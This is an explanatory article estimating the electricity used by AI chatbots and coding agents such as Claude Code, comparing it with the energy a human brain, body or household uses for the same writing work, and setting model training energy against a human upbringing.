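These figures are for one question and one reply. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code works in a loop. The model processes the request and generates a command, such as to open a file or run a program. The user's computer carries it out and sends back the result, and the model processes the whole conversation again before generating the next command. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, found that his conversations held about 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before he typed anything. One message from him could trigger five or ten calls to the model, each with a very long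 prompt.

Studies of other agents also find large increases. According to Ferra.ru's *Анализ* (2026), researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, found that a request to an agent takes 136.5 times as much electricity as an ordinary chatbot answer. The GPUs were idle more than half the time, waiting for outside services, but still drew power. Ferra.ru calls 136.5 an average, but it may be the top of a range. An online dashboard by Boettiger cites a 2025 study, possibly the same one, that found increases of 62 to 137 times for two ways of building agents.

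The International Energy Agency's estimates differ more. It puts a standard agent request at 1.1 watt-hours and one with reasoning, in which the model writes out long intermediate steps, at about 50, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Both figures cover only the GPUs. Multiplying them by 1.72, Google's ratio of total energy to accelerator energy, gives about 1.9 and 86 watt-hours.

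Most people still use AI for chat, and Ostrovsky reports that over 90% of American AI users use free chatbots. But a few heavy users can account for much of the electricity. An agent user who uses 3,000 watt-hours a day, a figure from the records below, uses as much as 1,250 people who each send ten median Gemini prompts a day. If one user in 1,250 used agents this heavily and the rest sent ten prompts a day, agents would use about half of the total electricity.

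Most of AI's electricity must go to work other than typical chatbot prompts, including training, agents, long documents, and AI that is not a chatbot. Epoch calculated in early 2025 that a billion ChatGPT messages a day at 0.3 watt-hours each would need 12.5 megawatts. Our World in Data puts AI-focused data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 155 terawatt-hours, an average of almost 18 gigawatts. At the median prompt's 0.24 watt-hours, that would be enough for more than 200 prompts a day for every person on Earth.

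### Couch's coding sessions

Claude Code saves the number of tokens in every call on the user's own computer, so a user can count tokens exactly and only has to estimate the energy per token. Couch, who writes software, did this for his own sessions. His median session had 24 calls to the model, five from messages he typed and 19 from the results of actions. The calls processed 592,439 tokens in total.

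To get energy per token, he started from Epoch's 40 watt-hours for a GPT-4o query with about 100,000 tokens of input and 530 of output. Anthropic charges five times as much for a token written as for a token read, and Couch assumed that energy follows the same ratio:

40 watt-hours ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) million tokens ≈ 390 watt-hours per million input tokens

Output tokens then take five times as much energy as input tokens, or 1,950 watt-hours per million. Most of an agent's input is text the model has already processed, which it can read back from the key-value cache. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for this, so Couch used 39 watt-hours per million tokens. For new text that the model stores in the cache, he used about 490, because Anthropic charges 25% extra.

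The result is 41 watt-hours for his median session. He often ran two or three sessions at once for hours, and his median day came to 1,300 watt-hours.

Couch calls this estimate "napkin math". It relies on prices, which are a weak guide to energy because they also reflect business strategy. Another weakness is that he started from Epoch's longest query, which he chose to avoid an underestimate. All his rates are fixed multiples of the input rate, so starting from Epoch's medium-length query would lower the session's estimate to about 21 watt-hours, and the short query would lower it to 12. He also applied an estimate for GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, whose size Anthropic has not disclosed.

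Couch compared his result with an estimate for Anthropic as a whole. He spent about $17.50 on a typical day, or roughly 75 watt-hours per dollar. At that rate, annual revenue of about $10 billion implies 85 megawatts for running Anthropic's models. Josh You of Epoch had estimated more than 80 megawatts. That figure is a minimum, so the comparison is better evidence against a large overestimate by Couch than against a large underestimate.

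### Hausfather's eight weeks

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather describes a similar record of his own use in *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink. Between 31 May and 25 July 2026, he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code. These led to over 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens, or nearly three million tokens per prompt. About 96% of the tokens were cache reads, in which the model went back over earlier text. Only 0.4% were text the model wrote.

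His central estimate is 170 kilowatt-hours, or 150 watt-hours per prompt, about 600 times Google's median. Anthropic publishes no energy per token, so he used three sets of published conversion factors: Couch's, those of the carbon-accounting company Watershed, and those of a tool called claude-carbon, which infers energy from prices. They gave totals from about 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours. Applying Couch's factors to Hausfather's rounded shares, and treating the remaining 3.6% of tokens as new text stored in the cache, shows where the energy goes:

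cache reads: 3,070 million tokens × 39 watt-hours per million ≈ 120 kilowatt-hours

new text: 115 million × 490 ≈ 56 kilowatt-hours

output: 13 million × 1,950 ≈ 25 kilowatt-hours

The cache reads matter most and are the least certain. In his central case, Hausfather assumes that a cached token takes 10% as much energy as a fresh one, again based on Anthropic's prices, and he tested values from 1% to 25%. In the calculation above, using 1% would reduce the 120 kilowatt-hours to 12, and using 25% would increase it to 300.

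An agent's energy per token depends on whether the analyst counts all the tokens it processes or only those it writes. Hausfather's model used 170 kilowatt-hours, which is 0.19 joules per token processed, or 48 joules per token written. The second figure is more than 20 times Epoch's figure for a chat answer. A figure for joules per token therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the count includes the input.

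Hausfather's median session used about 600 watt-hours, nearly 15 times as much as Couch's. Almost all of the difference comes from the amount of work. Hausfather's median session processed around ten million tokens, and his sessions often ran several agents on large data sets. Per million tokens, Couch's session used 69 watt-hours and Hausfather's used 60. These estimates are not independent, because Hausfather used Couch's factors as one of his three sets and both estimated the energy used for cached text from Anthropic's prices.

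Other estimates differ more. Hausfather cites a calculator by the writer Andy Masley that gives 459 watt-hours for a Claude Opus session of 100,000 tokens. That is over 60 times as much per token as Couch's estimate, unless the 100,000 counts only the tokens the model wrote. Watershed gives 50 to 500 watt-hours for a task in which an agent calls a leading model 5 to 50 times. Hausfather puts his uncertainty at about a factor of two in either direction, which seems too narrow because none of his methods uses a measurement of Claude's electricity use.

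Even the token counts can be wrong. Claude Code, which helped Hausfather with the analysis, at first doubled the total because there were two copies of the log files. He noticed only because the numbers seemed too high. The logs also repeat each call's totals on several lines, so adding up every line would have overstated his use by a factor of 2.2.

### What the companies disclose

No major AI company appears to have published a new per-prompt figure since 2025, and TechRadar was still using Google's 0.24 watt-hours in the second half of 2026. The French company Mistral reported in July 2025 that a typical 400-token answer produces 1.14 grams of carbon emissions, and it also published the answer's water use.

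California now requires large companies to report their emissions, and the first reports, from about 2,500 companies, were due in November 2026, according to Marketplace's *California wants receipts on AI’s impact on climate change* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a carbon report before then. The law covers a company's own emissions and those from the power it buys, but a company-wide total does not show the energy used per answer. Eric Masanet, who studies data centres at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that technology companies' reports have not listed AI separately.

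Outsiders are improving their estimates. In September 2026 the consultancy Sustainable AI Group launched CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of models that only their owners can run. The group measures the energy that downloadable models use on known hardware, then estimates a range for a closed model from those that perform most like it. The group's *CLEER Dashboard* draws on more than 2,400 test runs and 425 million tokens, and assumes a PUE of 1.45. These estimates are based on measurements of real models instead of guesses from prices, but two models that perform alike may still differ in size and in how efficiently their owners run them.

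### From a short chat to a day of agent work

In the table, "inferred" means someone calculated the energy from assumptions about the model and hardware. For the Claude Code rows, the token counts are exact and only the energy per token is inferred. The ranges in brackets are Hausfather's.

| Use | Watt-hours | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 | Measured by Google | Elsworth and colleagues |
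| GPT-4o answer of 500 tokens | 0.3 | Inferred | Epoch AI |
| Average ChatGPT query, June 2025 | 0.34 | Stated by Altman without a method | Willison |
| 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of development | 0.6 | Inferred | Ostrovsky |
| Standard agent request, GPUs only | 1.1 | Inferred | Our World in Data |
| GPT-4o answer to a 10,000-token prompt | 2.5 | Inferred | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4o answer to a 100,000-token prompt | 40 | Inferred | Epoch AI |
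| Median Claude Code session, Couch | 41 | Tokens counted, energy inferred | Couch |
| Agent request with reasoning, GPUs only | 50 | Inferred | Our World in Data |
| Average Claude Code prompt, Hausfather | 150 (60 to 290) | Tokens counted, energy inferred | The Climate Brink |
| Median Claude Code session, Hausfather | 600 (250 to 1,200) | Tokens counted, energy inferred | The Climate Brink |
| Median day of Claude Code, Couch | 1,300 | Tokens counted, energy inferred | Couch |
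| Average day of Claude Code, Hausfather | 3,000 (1,200 to 5,900) | Tokens counted, energy inferred | The Climate Brink |
| Heaviest day of Claude Code, Hausfather | 11,000 | Tokens counted, energy inferred | The Climate Brink |

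## How much energy a person uses for the same task

A person who takes an hour to write 300 words uses about 20 watt-hours in the brain alone, nearly 60 times what a chatbot uses to produce a text of that length. But an AI agent can use more energy on one task than a person's whole body uses in an hour. The result depends on how much work the AI does and on which energy uses the analyst counts for the person and for the AI.

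A fair comparison needs the same task, done to the same standard, with a stated boundary on which energy is counted for the person and the machine. Bahi (2026) compiled 134 published estimates of AI's energy use in the *TokWatt* database and attributes most of the disagreement among them to differences in the task or the boundary. Bahi adjusts the estimates to include the accelerators, the rest of the server and the building's overhead, but leaves out idle machines and the manufacture of the hardware. For a person, the boundary can be the brain, the body or everything the person uses.

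### Joules per word

Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 6 joules per word is for speech at the median rate. He assumes most speech is between 100 and 300 words a minute, which gives a range of 4 to 12 joules per word. To estimate the energy language models use per word, he doubled the measured energy per token of 12 models on recent Nvidia chips, assuming that a word averages two tokens. The models used less energy per word than the speakers, with a p-value below 0.001. The p-value adds little evidence, because the speaking rates come from an assumed distribution, not a sample of real people.

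Two tokens per word is also a high estimate for English. Epoch AI equates 500 tokens with about 400 words, or 1.25 tokens per word. At Epoch's figure of 2.1 joules per token, GPT-4o uses 2.6 joules per word, or 4.2 if a word is two tokens. Both are below the speaker's 6 joules per word.

The models' advantage depends on batching. A Blackwell Ultra serving one user consumes 17.6 joules per token, or 22 joules per word, nearly four times as much as the speaker uses.

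*The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an author writes 300 words an hour, a rate attributed to Mark Twain. At that speed, the brain uses 240 joules per word.

Olin-Ammentorp also cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister (2025) that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, whether the person is talking, solving a Rubik's cube or playing a video game. Ten bits are enough to pick one option from about 1,000 equally likely ones. On a 20-watt brain, this comes to:

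20 joules per second ÷ 10 bits per second = 2 joules per bit

For speech, at three bits per word, this estimate again gives 6 joules per word. It is more useful for other tasks, because it suggests that using speech as the example did not make people look unusually inefficient. But it counts only the information in a person's actions, and by Olin-Ammentorp's figures, the brain performs at least 7 trillion synaptic operations for each bit of that information.

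### An hour of writing

The energy attributed to an hour of writing varies 500-fold depending on what is counted. The brain uses 20 watt-hours and the whole body uses 100. *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) gives US averages per person of 4,437 kilowatt-hours a year for home electricity and 88,200 for all energy, including transport and industry. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, these come to about 510 and 10,000 watt-hours for each hour.

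The next table shows each of these figures divided by Bahi's values for three kinds of AI work. A number below 1 means the AI uses more energy than the person.

| What counts as the person | Watt-hours in an hour | Compared with a short chat answer (0.34) | Compared with a reasoning answer (4.7) | Compared with an agent task (150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 | 59 | 4.3 | 0.13 |
| Whole body | 100 | 290 | 21 | 0.67 |
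| An American's home electricity | 510 | 1,500 | 110 | 3.4 |
| All the energy an American uses | 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,100 | 67 |

A single chat answer uses less energy than the person does, wherever the boundary is drawn. An agent task uses more energy than the brain or the body but less than the American's home. The last column applies to an hour's work that also involves something like searching through files and revising several drafts, because an agent would not need 150 watt-hours just to write 300 words.

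The chat figure is the most reliable of the three. Five estimates for ordinary commercial chatbots fall between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours after Bahi adjusted them to the same system boundaries. The reasoning figure comes almost entirely from one modelling study and could be anywhere from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours. The agent figure is Hausfather's estimate from The Climate Brink, so it is not new evidence.

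The first row slightly favours the brain, since it compares a brain alone with a whole data centre. The accelerators use about 0.2 of the 0.34 watt-hours, and the brain uses 100 times as much as the accelerators. The last row favours the AI, because it includes the fuel burned in power stations for the person but counts only electricity for the AI. Power stations lose energy as heat, so the ratios in that row could be up to three times too high.

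A person's energy use also depends on where they live. Ren and colleagues put home electricity in India at 349 kilowatt-hours per person a year, or 40 watt-hours an hour. That is less than the person's own body uses, and just over a quarter of what an agent task would use.

### A day's work

On a longer task, an AI agent can use about as much energy as a person's brain, because it may process hundreds of thousands of tokens. Tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, take a person about 404 minutes, during which the brain uses 135 watt-hours and the body uses 670. If an agent uses between 50 and 500 watt-hours, that is between about a third of the brain's energy and nearly four times as much, but less than the body's.

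That range for the agent is very rough. Processing 600,000 tokens would take about 41 watt-hours at the average rate for Couch's coding sessions, where the model had already processed most of the text. If the model had to write all 600,000 tokens, it would use about 1,170 watt-hours at Couch's rate for output.

The comparison also assumes that the agent's work is as good as the person's. If some of it is not, the useful measure is the energy for each result that someone accepts:

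energy per accepted result = (AI energy + energy of the person checking) ÷ share of results accepted

Whether a person or an AI agent uses less energy for the same task can depend on whether we count only the person's brain or the whole body. Suppose an agent uses 150 watt-hours per attempt, a person spends an hour checking each result, and half the results are good enough. If we count only the checker's brain, each accepted result takes (150 + 20) ÷ 0.5 = 340 watt-hours, well over the 135 that a brain would use to do the task unaided. If we count the whole body, each accepted result takes (150 + 100) ÷ 0.5 = 500 watt-hours, less than the 670 that a person's body would use to do the task unaided.

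Bahi gives 2,150 watt-hours for a day of using coding agents, based on the logs of Couch and Hausfather. In eight hours, a programmer's brain uses 160 watt-hours and the whole body uses 800. The agents would have to do about 13 days of a programmer's work in that day to match the brain's efficiency, or 2.7 days' work to match the body's. The logs record tokens, not how long the same work would have taken by hand, so they cannot be used to determine whether the agents reach either level.

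### Emissions from a page and a picture

Tomlinson and colleagues compared carbon emissions instead of energy, and drew the human boundary as widely as possible. For ChatGPT, they added a share of training to an informal online estimate for each query. They assumed that OpenAI retrained the model from scratch every month and served 10 million queries a day:

training: 552 tonnes ÷ 300 million queries = 1.84 grams per query

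answering: 3.82 tonnes a day ÷ 10 million queries = 0.38 grams per query

The total is 2.2 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. The figure for a human writer is the share of the person's yearly emissions that corresponds to the time spent writing the page. An American emits about 15 tonnes a year, or 1.7 kilograms an hour, so a 250-word page accounts for about 1,400 grams. For a resident of India, the figure is 180 grams.

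The paper concludes that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page than a person. For ChatGPT, it gives ratios of 1,100 for an American and 130 for an Indian, but dividing the figures above gives only about 640 and 80. The paper's calculation may count more than one page per query, which would explain the difference.

For illustration, they divided a typical price of $200 by an hourly rate of $62.50 to get 3.2 hours per picture. An American illustrator then emits 5,500 grams per picture, compared with about 2 grams for an image from DALL-E 2 or Midjourney. Across both countries and both systems, AI emitted 310 to 2,900 times less. The AI figures are weak because the one for DALL-E 2 assumes that it emits as much as ChatGPT, and the one for Midjourney is based on a loose remark by its chief executive about the number of operations per image. Still, the estimate of 4.5 watt-hours for a Midjourney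 image falls within Bahi's range of 0.63 to 13, and an illustrator's brain alone would use 64 watt-hours in 3.2 hours.

Ren and colleagues, who include three of the original four authors, later used a narrower measure of the writer's energy use, counting only home electricity. They compared a person writing a 500-word page with Llama-3-70B, a medium-sized language model. The human used 44 times as much energy in the US and 3.4 times as much in India. They estimated that the model used 19.5 watt-hours for the page, or about 105 joules per token. Later benchmark results suggest 2 to 4 joules per token for a model of this size, which would raise the US ratio above 1,000.

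### The time spent prompting and checking

People who use AI still have to write a prompt and read the result. Tomlinson and colleagues estimate that an American who spends a minute writing a prompt and four seconds waiting for the answer emits 30 grams of CO2 equivalent, about 15 times what the AI emits. They cite this in support of their conclusion, but including it raises the emissions of an AI-written page from 2.2 grams to 32 and cuts AI's advantage over the human writer from 640 times to about 44. If the person also spends ten minutes checking the page, the advantage falls to about 4 times.

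The study leaves out revision because people revise both kinds of text. That is reasonable only if revising takes equally long in both cases, which the study recommends checking in future work. It counts human emissions so broadly that nearly all of the total comes from the person's time, so it mostly measures how much time AI saves.

Tomlinson and colleagues also assume that the AI's text is good enough for the purpose, and they accept that an AI would effectively need infinite energy for a task it cannot do. Newer models can do many tasks that ChatGPT could not do in early 2023, but often by writing out their reasoning or working as agents, which takes much more energy than the short answers in the study. We therefore can't infer much about how AI and people compare on a difficult report from the ratio for a simple page.

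### Average and marginal energy

Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher and climate lead at Hugging Face, rejected the method altogether. She told VentureBeat, in *How much energy does AI use compared to humans*, that researchers cannot attribute the footprint of a person's whole life to their profession, and that people are not comparable to objects. Techopedia adds that people's consumption isn't "switched off" like a machine's. The American still eats, drives and heats a house if AI writes the page.

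Ren and colleagues reply that an employer's wages pay for part of a person's life, including housing and food, and not only for the calories burned in typing. They think environmental accounting should work the same way. Tomlinson gave another defence in an interview published by UC Irvine (2023). He said AI does the work of a human collaborator and people should compare it with one, although he called it "a train wreck" compared with a word processor.

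The two sides are using different measures. Average energy is everything a person uses divided by the hours in which they use it. Marginal energy is the change in energy use when the person does the task instead of something else. For an hour of writing on a laptop, the marginal amount is small:

extra energy used by the brain, at 5% above rest: 1 watt-hour

laptop, at the 75 watts Tomlinson and colleagues assume: 75 watt-hours

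total: 76 watt-hours

The laptop uses nearly all of this energy, and the total is less than 1% of the 10,000 watt-hours that average accounting gives for an American. If the laptop would have been on anyway, the task adds only one watt-hour.

Marginal energy is the right measure for an environmental question, such as whether emissions fall when a company gives its writing to AI. They fall only if someone uses less energy as a result. A writer who gets a draft from a chatbot and shuts the laptop for an hour saves about 75 watt-hours. If the writer starts on another job instead, there is no saving and the chatbot adds 0.34 watt-hours. An agent that uses 150 watt-hours raises total energy use in both cases.

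Larger savings are possible if a company needs less office space or fewer people commute. *MADP* (2026), a study of automated invoice processing, attributes 3.5 kilograms of emissions a day to an office worker's commuting, heating, cooling and equipment. That is about 440 grams an hour over an eight-hour day, a quarter of the figure Tomlinson and colleagues use. It is closer to what an employer could avoid, although a worker who moves to another office will produce much the same emissions there.

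AI also has a marginal figure. In the earlier example of a Blackwell Ultra serving 100 users, each token takes 0.23 joules on average, but one more user adds only 0.056 joules per token because the chip is already reading the weights. Over several years the average is the better guide, because companies build more data centres as use grows. The same reasoning doesn't apply to people, because their number doesn't depend on demand for written pages.

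The average energy use of the brain or body is a better measure of efficiency than the extra energy used during a task, because the brain needs its other 20 watts as well as the one extra watt to write a page. The figures of 6 joules per word and 20 watt-hours per hour of writing are averages of this kind. They measure how much energy the system needs while it works, not how much would be saved by replacing the writer.

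### More pages, more energy

People also produce more writing when it becomes cheaper. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that companies may tailor every book, film and worksheet to each individual, which could greatly increase AI's total emissions. The ratios in the table give a rough idea of how much energy use could grow. A writer who asks for 59 drafts in an hour uses as much energy in the data centre as their brain uses in that hour, and a single agent task uses more than seven times as much.

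Bahi calculates the energy used in some illustrative days of AI use, which are not forecasts. A day with twenty short answers and three reasoning answers takes 21 watt-hours, an average of just under one watt. A day with twenty short answers and ten agent tasks takes 1,510 watt-hours, an average of 63 watts. That is three times the power of the user's brain, and it is in addition to the energy the brain uses.

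## The energy cost of learning: training runs and human upbringing

The energy a chatbot or a writer uses to produce one page does not include the energy it took to train the model or raise the writer. Sam Altman raised this point in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), his interviewer had mentioned a claim that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several smartphone battery charges.

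Altman rejected the claim. He also called it unfair to compare the energy for training a model with the energy a person needs for a single query (Business Today, 2026). Training a human, he said, takes "20 years of life and all of the food you eat during that time". He also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived, who learned to avoid predators and to do science. He thought a fair comparison would be between the energy a trained model needs to answer a question and the energy a person needs. On that measure, he said, AI has "probably" caught up already, according to *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The figures for energy per task support him for short chat answers.

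Most of the criticism was moral. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, wrote that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. Futurism called the remarks tone-deaf. According to Antena 3's *Declaraţia ciudată a lui Sam Altman care ne arată cum gândesc miliardarii*, Futurism's editorial argued that the energy used to raise people at least keeps them alive, by feeding and warming them. This is a sound objection to treating the energy used in childhood as an input to production, because parents don't feed children in order to get answers from them later.

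TweakTown, in *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient*, accused Altman of counting a person's whole life but not the model's training. His words are ambiguous, because he compared a trained model with "a human" without saying whether the human's upbringing counts. If he meant to exclude learning on both sides, the comparison is even-handed, but then the 20 years of food are irrelevant to it.

### Twenty years of food

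The energy a person uses while growing up is easy to estimate. For the brain alone, and for the whole body:

20 watts × 20 years × 8,760 hours a year = 3.5 megawatt-hours

100 watts × 20 years × 8,760 hours a year = 17.5 megawatt-hours

The larger figure is closer to what Altman described, because food feeds the whole body. It is based on a resting adult's energy use, which is too high for an infant and leaves out exercise at every age. An American's total energy use over 20 years, including transport and industry, is about 1,760 megawatt-hours (a megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours), based on the yearly average that Ren and colleagues reported.

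### How analysts estimate a training run

To estimate the energy of a training run, outsiders multiply the hours that the chips ran by the power of each chip, and then add overheads. Epoch AI did this for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025:

246 million H100-hours × 700 watts = 172 gigawatt-hours

with the rest of the computing equipment: × 2.03 = 350

with cooling and power losses: × 1.2 = 420

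with average power at three-quarters of the peak: × 0.75 = 315

Epoch's published estimate of the energy used to train Grok 4 is 310 gigawatt-hours. The number of chip-hours is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch inferred it from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and from xAI's public statements about scaling up, which Epoch describes as often vague.

The energy used per chip-hour is better established. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the power draw of the chips that trained Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, more than once a second. Training the base version of the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, took 1.12 million H100-hours and 1,515 megawatt-hours, or 1.35 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour. At that rate, Grok 4's chip-hours would have used about 330 gigawatt-hours, within 10%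 of Epoch's figure. The check is only partly independent, because Morrison and colleagues took their allowance for servers and networking from Epoch.

Older models took much less energy to train. Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that OpenAI had used 1,287 megawatt-hours to train GPT-3, its main language model of 2020. In *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, Masley uses a high-end figure of 15,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide for GPT-4, released in 2023, partly to allow for failed runs. That corresponds to 31 gigawatt-hours if the electricity was as carbon-intensive as Grok 4's, or 45 if it was as carbon-intensive as Olmo 3's.

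No developer appears to have published the energy used to train a leading closed model of 2026. According to Ostrovsky, the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. If that trend continued after Grok 4, training a model one year newer for the same length of time would take about 620 gigawatt-hours. This extrapolation does not describe any particular model.

| Training or upbringing | Megawatt-hours | Multiple of a 20-year upbringing at 100 watts |
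|---|---|---|
| Human brain, 20 years | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Human body, 20 years | 17.5 | 1 |
| Olmo 3 base model, 7 billion weights | 315 | 18 |
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | 73 |
| Olmo 3 base model, 32 billion weights | 1,515 | 86 |
| All the energy an American uses in 20 years | 1,760 | 100 |
| GPT-4, converted from emissions | 31,000 to 45,000 | 1,700 to 2,600 |
| Grok 4 | 310,000 | 18,000 |

Altman is right that raising a person takes a lot of energy, but training a leading model takes thousands of times more. Even counting all the energy an American uses while growing up, training Grok 4 took about as much as 176 upbringings. Ostrovsky compares it to the energy a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, including transport and industry. Counting only electricity used at home, the town would have about 70,000 people.

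Olin-Ammentorp's comparison seems more favorable to AI. He multiplied 25 years, roughly a generation, by the body's 100 watts and found that this equals the energy for training a model with about 10 billion weights. He counted the whole body because all of it may help gather the information a person learns from. But 25 years at 100 watts is 22 megawatt-hours, and training the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has only 7 billion weights, took 14 times as much. Training energy also depends on the amount of text, since twice as much text takes about twice as much computation. Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, which probably explains much of the difference.

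### Experiments and failed runs

Most published figures cover only the final run, the one that produces the released model. Before it, developers try out settings on smaller models, test mixtures of training data, generate artificial text to train on, and abandon runs that go wrong. Morrison and colleagues give the fullest account of this work. From their emissions figures, the 12.3 gigawatt-hours behind Olmo 3 divide as follows:

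| Part of the work | Gigawatt-hours |
|---|---|
| Final runs, all versions | 1.9 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 8.3 |
| Generating training data | 2.0 |

Experiments and failed runs took 82% of the chip-hours not spent on generating data, up from about half in the same group's earlier study. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the growing number of training stages. After the base model learns to predict text, developers train it further on examples and on problems with checkable answers, and each stage needs its own experiments.

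The last of these stages also makes reasoning models energy-intensive to train. The model writes long solutions, averaging over 10,000 tokens each, and a program rewards the correct ones. This further training took 17 times as much energy for the reasoning version of the larger Olmo 3 as for the version that follows instructions directly. Writing the solutions accounted for 87% of that energy.

Company accounts suggest a similar split elsewhere. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The latter two, both Chinese companies, had disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. If final runs made up the same shares of xAI's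 energy use, the research behind Grok 4 would have taken between 1,400 and 3,200 gigawatt-hours. This range is loose because it assumes that energy use is proportional to spending, though experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, and because a company's research budget also pays for work on other models.

Failed runs may matter less than their number suggests. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examines every run behind Moshi, a speech model. It finds that failed runs were ten times as common as ablations (runs that remove one component to test its effect) but less intensive. Of all the runs, 13% used nearly 90% of the computation.

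### What in human life corresponds to training

Altman's remark covers a person's own upbringing, biological evolution and the growth of science. These took enormously different amounts of energy, so the result of the comparison depends on which one is counted.

Upbringing is the closest match to what happens inside the network. Experience changes the strength of a child's synapses, much as data change a model's weights. In an online forum discussion, one writer claimed that "training the brain is called evolution", and a commenter objected that the genome is more like the code of a learning program than like a trained network. Children learn Mandarin or English within a few years, and neither language is in their DNA. The commenter proposed multiplying Carlsmith's estimate for the brain by a billion seconds, about 31 years:

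10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOPs

Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ FLOPs, a hundred times as many as the brain performs during a human upbringing. The two totals would be equal if the brain ran at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

The main difficulty with this match is how little text a child needs. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a person who takes in 2,000 words an hour meets about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. At 10 to 100 trillion tokens, that is 50,000 to 500,000 times as many. This also explains most of the difference in energy:

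human body: 17.5 megawatt-hours ÷ 200 million tokens = 315 joules per token

Grok 4: 310 gigawatt-hours ÷ 10 to 100 trillion tokens = 11 to 112 joules per token

The brain alone uses 63 joules per token, in the middle of the range for Grok 4. xAI's token count is unknown, so the range is the general one for frontier models. On these figures, the model uses about as much energy as a brain for each token it learns from, but training takes much more energy in total because the model needs many more tokens. The token count ignores everything a child learns from sight, touch and play, so it somewhat exaggerates the difference in data.

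Evolution might account for the rest. A newborn's brain already has an elaborate structure, while the weights of a new language model start as random numbers, so training may have to supply some of what a child inherits. The forum writer matched GPT-3 to a bee, whose brain performs about as many operations per second, and estimated evolution's computation by multiplying the computation of all the nervous systems in the bee's ancestry by the time those ancestors took to evolve. By this estimate, evolution was at least 15 orders of magnitude less efficient than the training of GPT-3. Commenters doubted that anyone can estimate evolution's computation, and the result changes with the choice of animal.

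There is a better reason not to charge evolution to the human side alone. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and those people had evolved brains. If the 100 billion ancestors belong in the energy bill for a human answer, they belong in the bill for ChatGPT's answer too. The inheritance is also shared. Suppose each of the 100 billion people used 17.5 megawatt-hours. Divided among the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the total is about 220 megawatt-hours each, less than the smaller Olmo 3 model took. (The far longer history before humans would add much more.)

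Dario Amodei of Anthropic takes a position between the two. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he called the difference between human and machine learning a genuine puzzle but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He placed training in "the middle space between human evolution and human on-the-spot learning", as quoted by zby in *LLM learning phases fall between human learning modes*. In his view, what a model learns from the text of a conversation falls between a person's long-term and short-term learning. Critics of Altman noticed the similarity, and Kritik Bakış's *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026) mentions both men's comparisons together. But Amodei's comparison is about how learning works and does not depend on any claim about energy.

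The remaining candidate is accumulated culture, which includes "how to figure out science" because people learn that from others rather than inheriting it through evolution. A frontier model trains on a large share of the text on the internet, so it covers law, medicine and programming in many languages, which no single person does. The education of many specialists may therefore be a fairer comparison. Training Grok 4 took as much energy as the bodies of 18,000 people use during their upbringing.

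A participant in the forum discussion argued that producing one world champion at the board game Go takes at least tens of thousands of children in full-time Go schools, nearly all of whom fail, while a single training run produces a program that plays better. Ten thousand upbringings at 17.5 megawatt-hours each come to 175 gigawatt-hours, more than half the energy used to train Grok 4. Another participant replied that Go professionals can also cook, file taxes and watch television, so it makes little sense to attribute all the energy of their lives to Go.

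A model's breadth of knowledge is a good reason to compare it with more than one person. But counting the energy behind human culture raises the same problem as counting the energy behind evolution. Training and schooling both copy knowledge that other people spent their lives producing, and the 310 gigawatt-hours do not include the energy those people used.

One upbringing is the best counterpart of one final training run when comparing energy use, because both start from an existing design and learn from experience. The developers' experiments and failed runs are closer to evolution, since they search for the design. This comparison still favours the human somewhat, because a child inherits more than an untrained network does.

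### Spreading the cost over many answers

A trained model is a file of numbers, so copying it takes almost no energy compared with training it, and data centres can run thousands of copies at once. But every person has to learn arithmetic from the beginning. Raising a million people takes 17.5 million megawatt-hours of food energy, 56 times as much energy as training Grok 4.

Spreading a one-off cost over everything it helps to produce is called amortisation. Suppose that a model with Grok 4's training energy answers a billion questions a day, the volume that Epoch once assumed for ChatGPT, and that its owner replaces it after a year:

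310 billion watt-hours ÷ 365 billion answers = 0.85 watt-hours per answer

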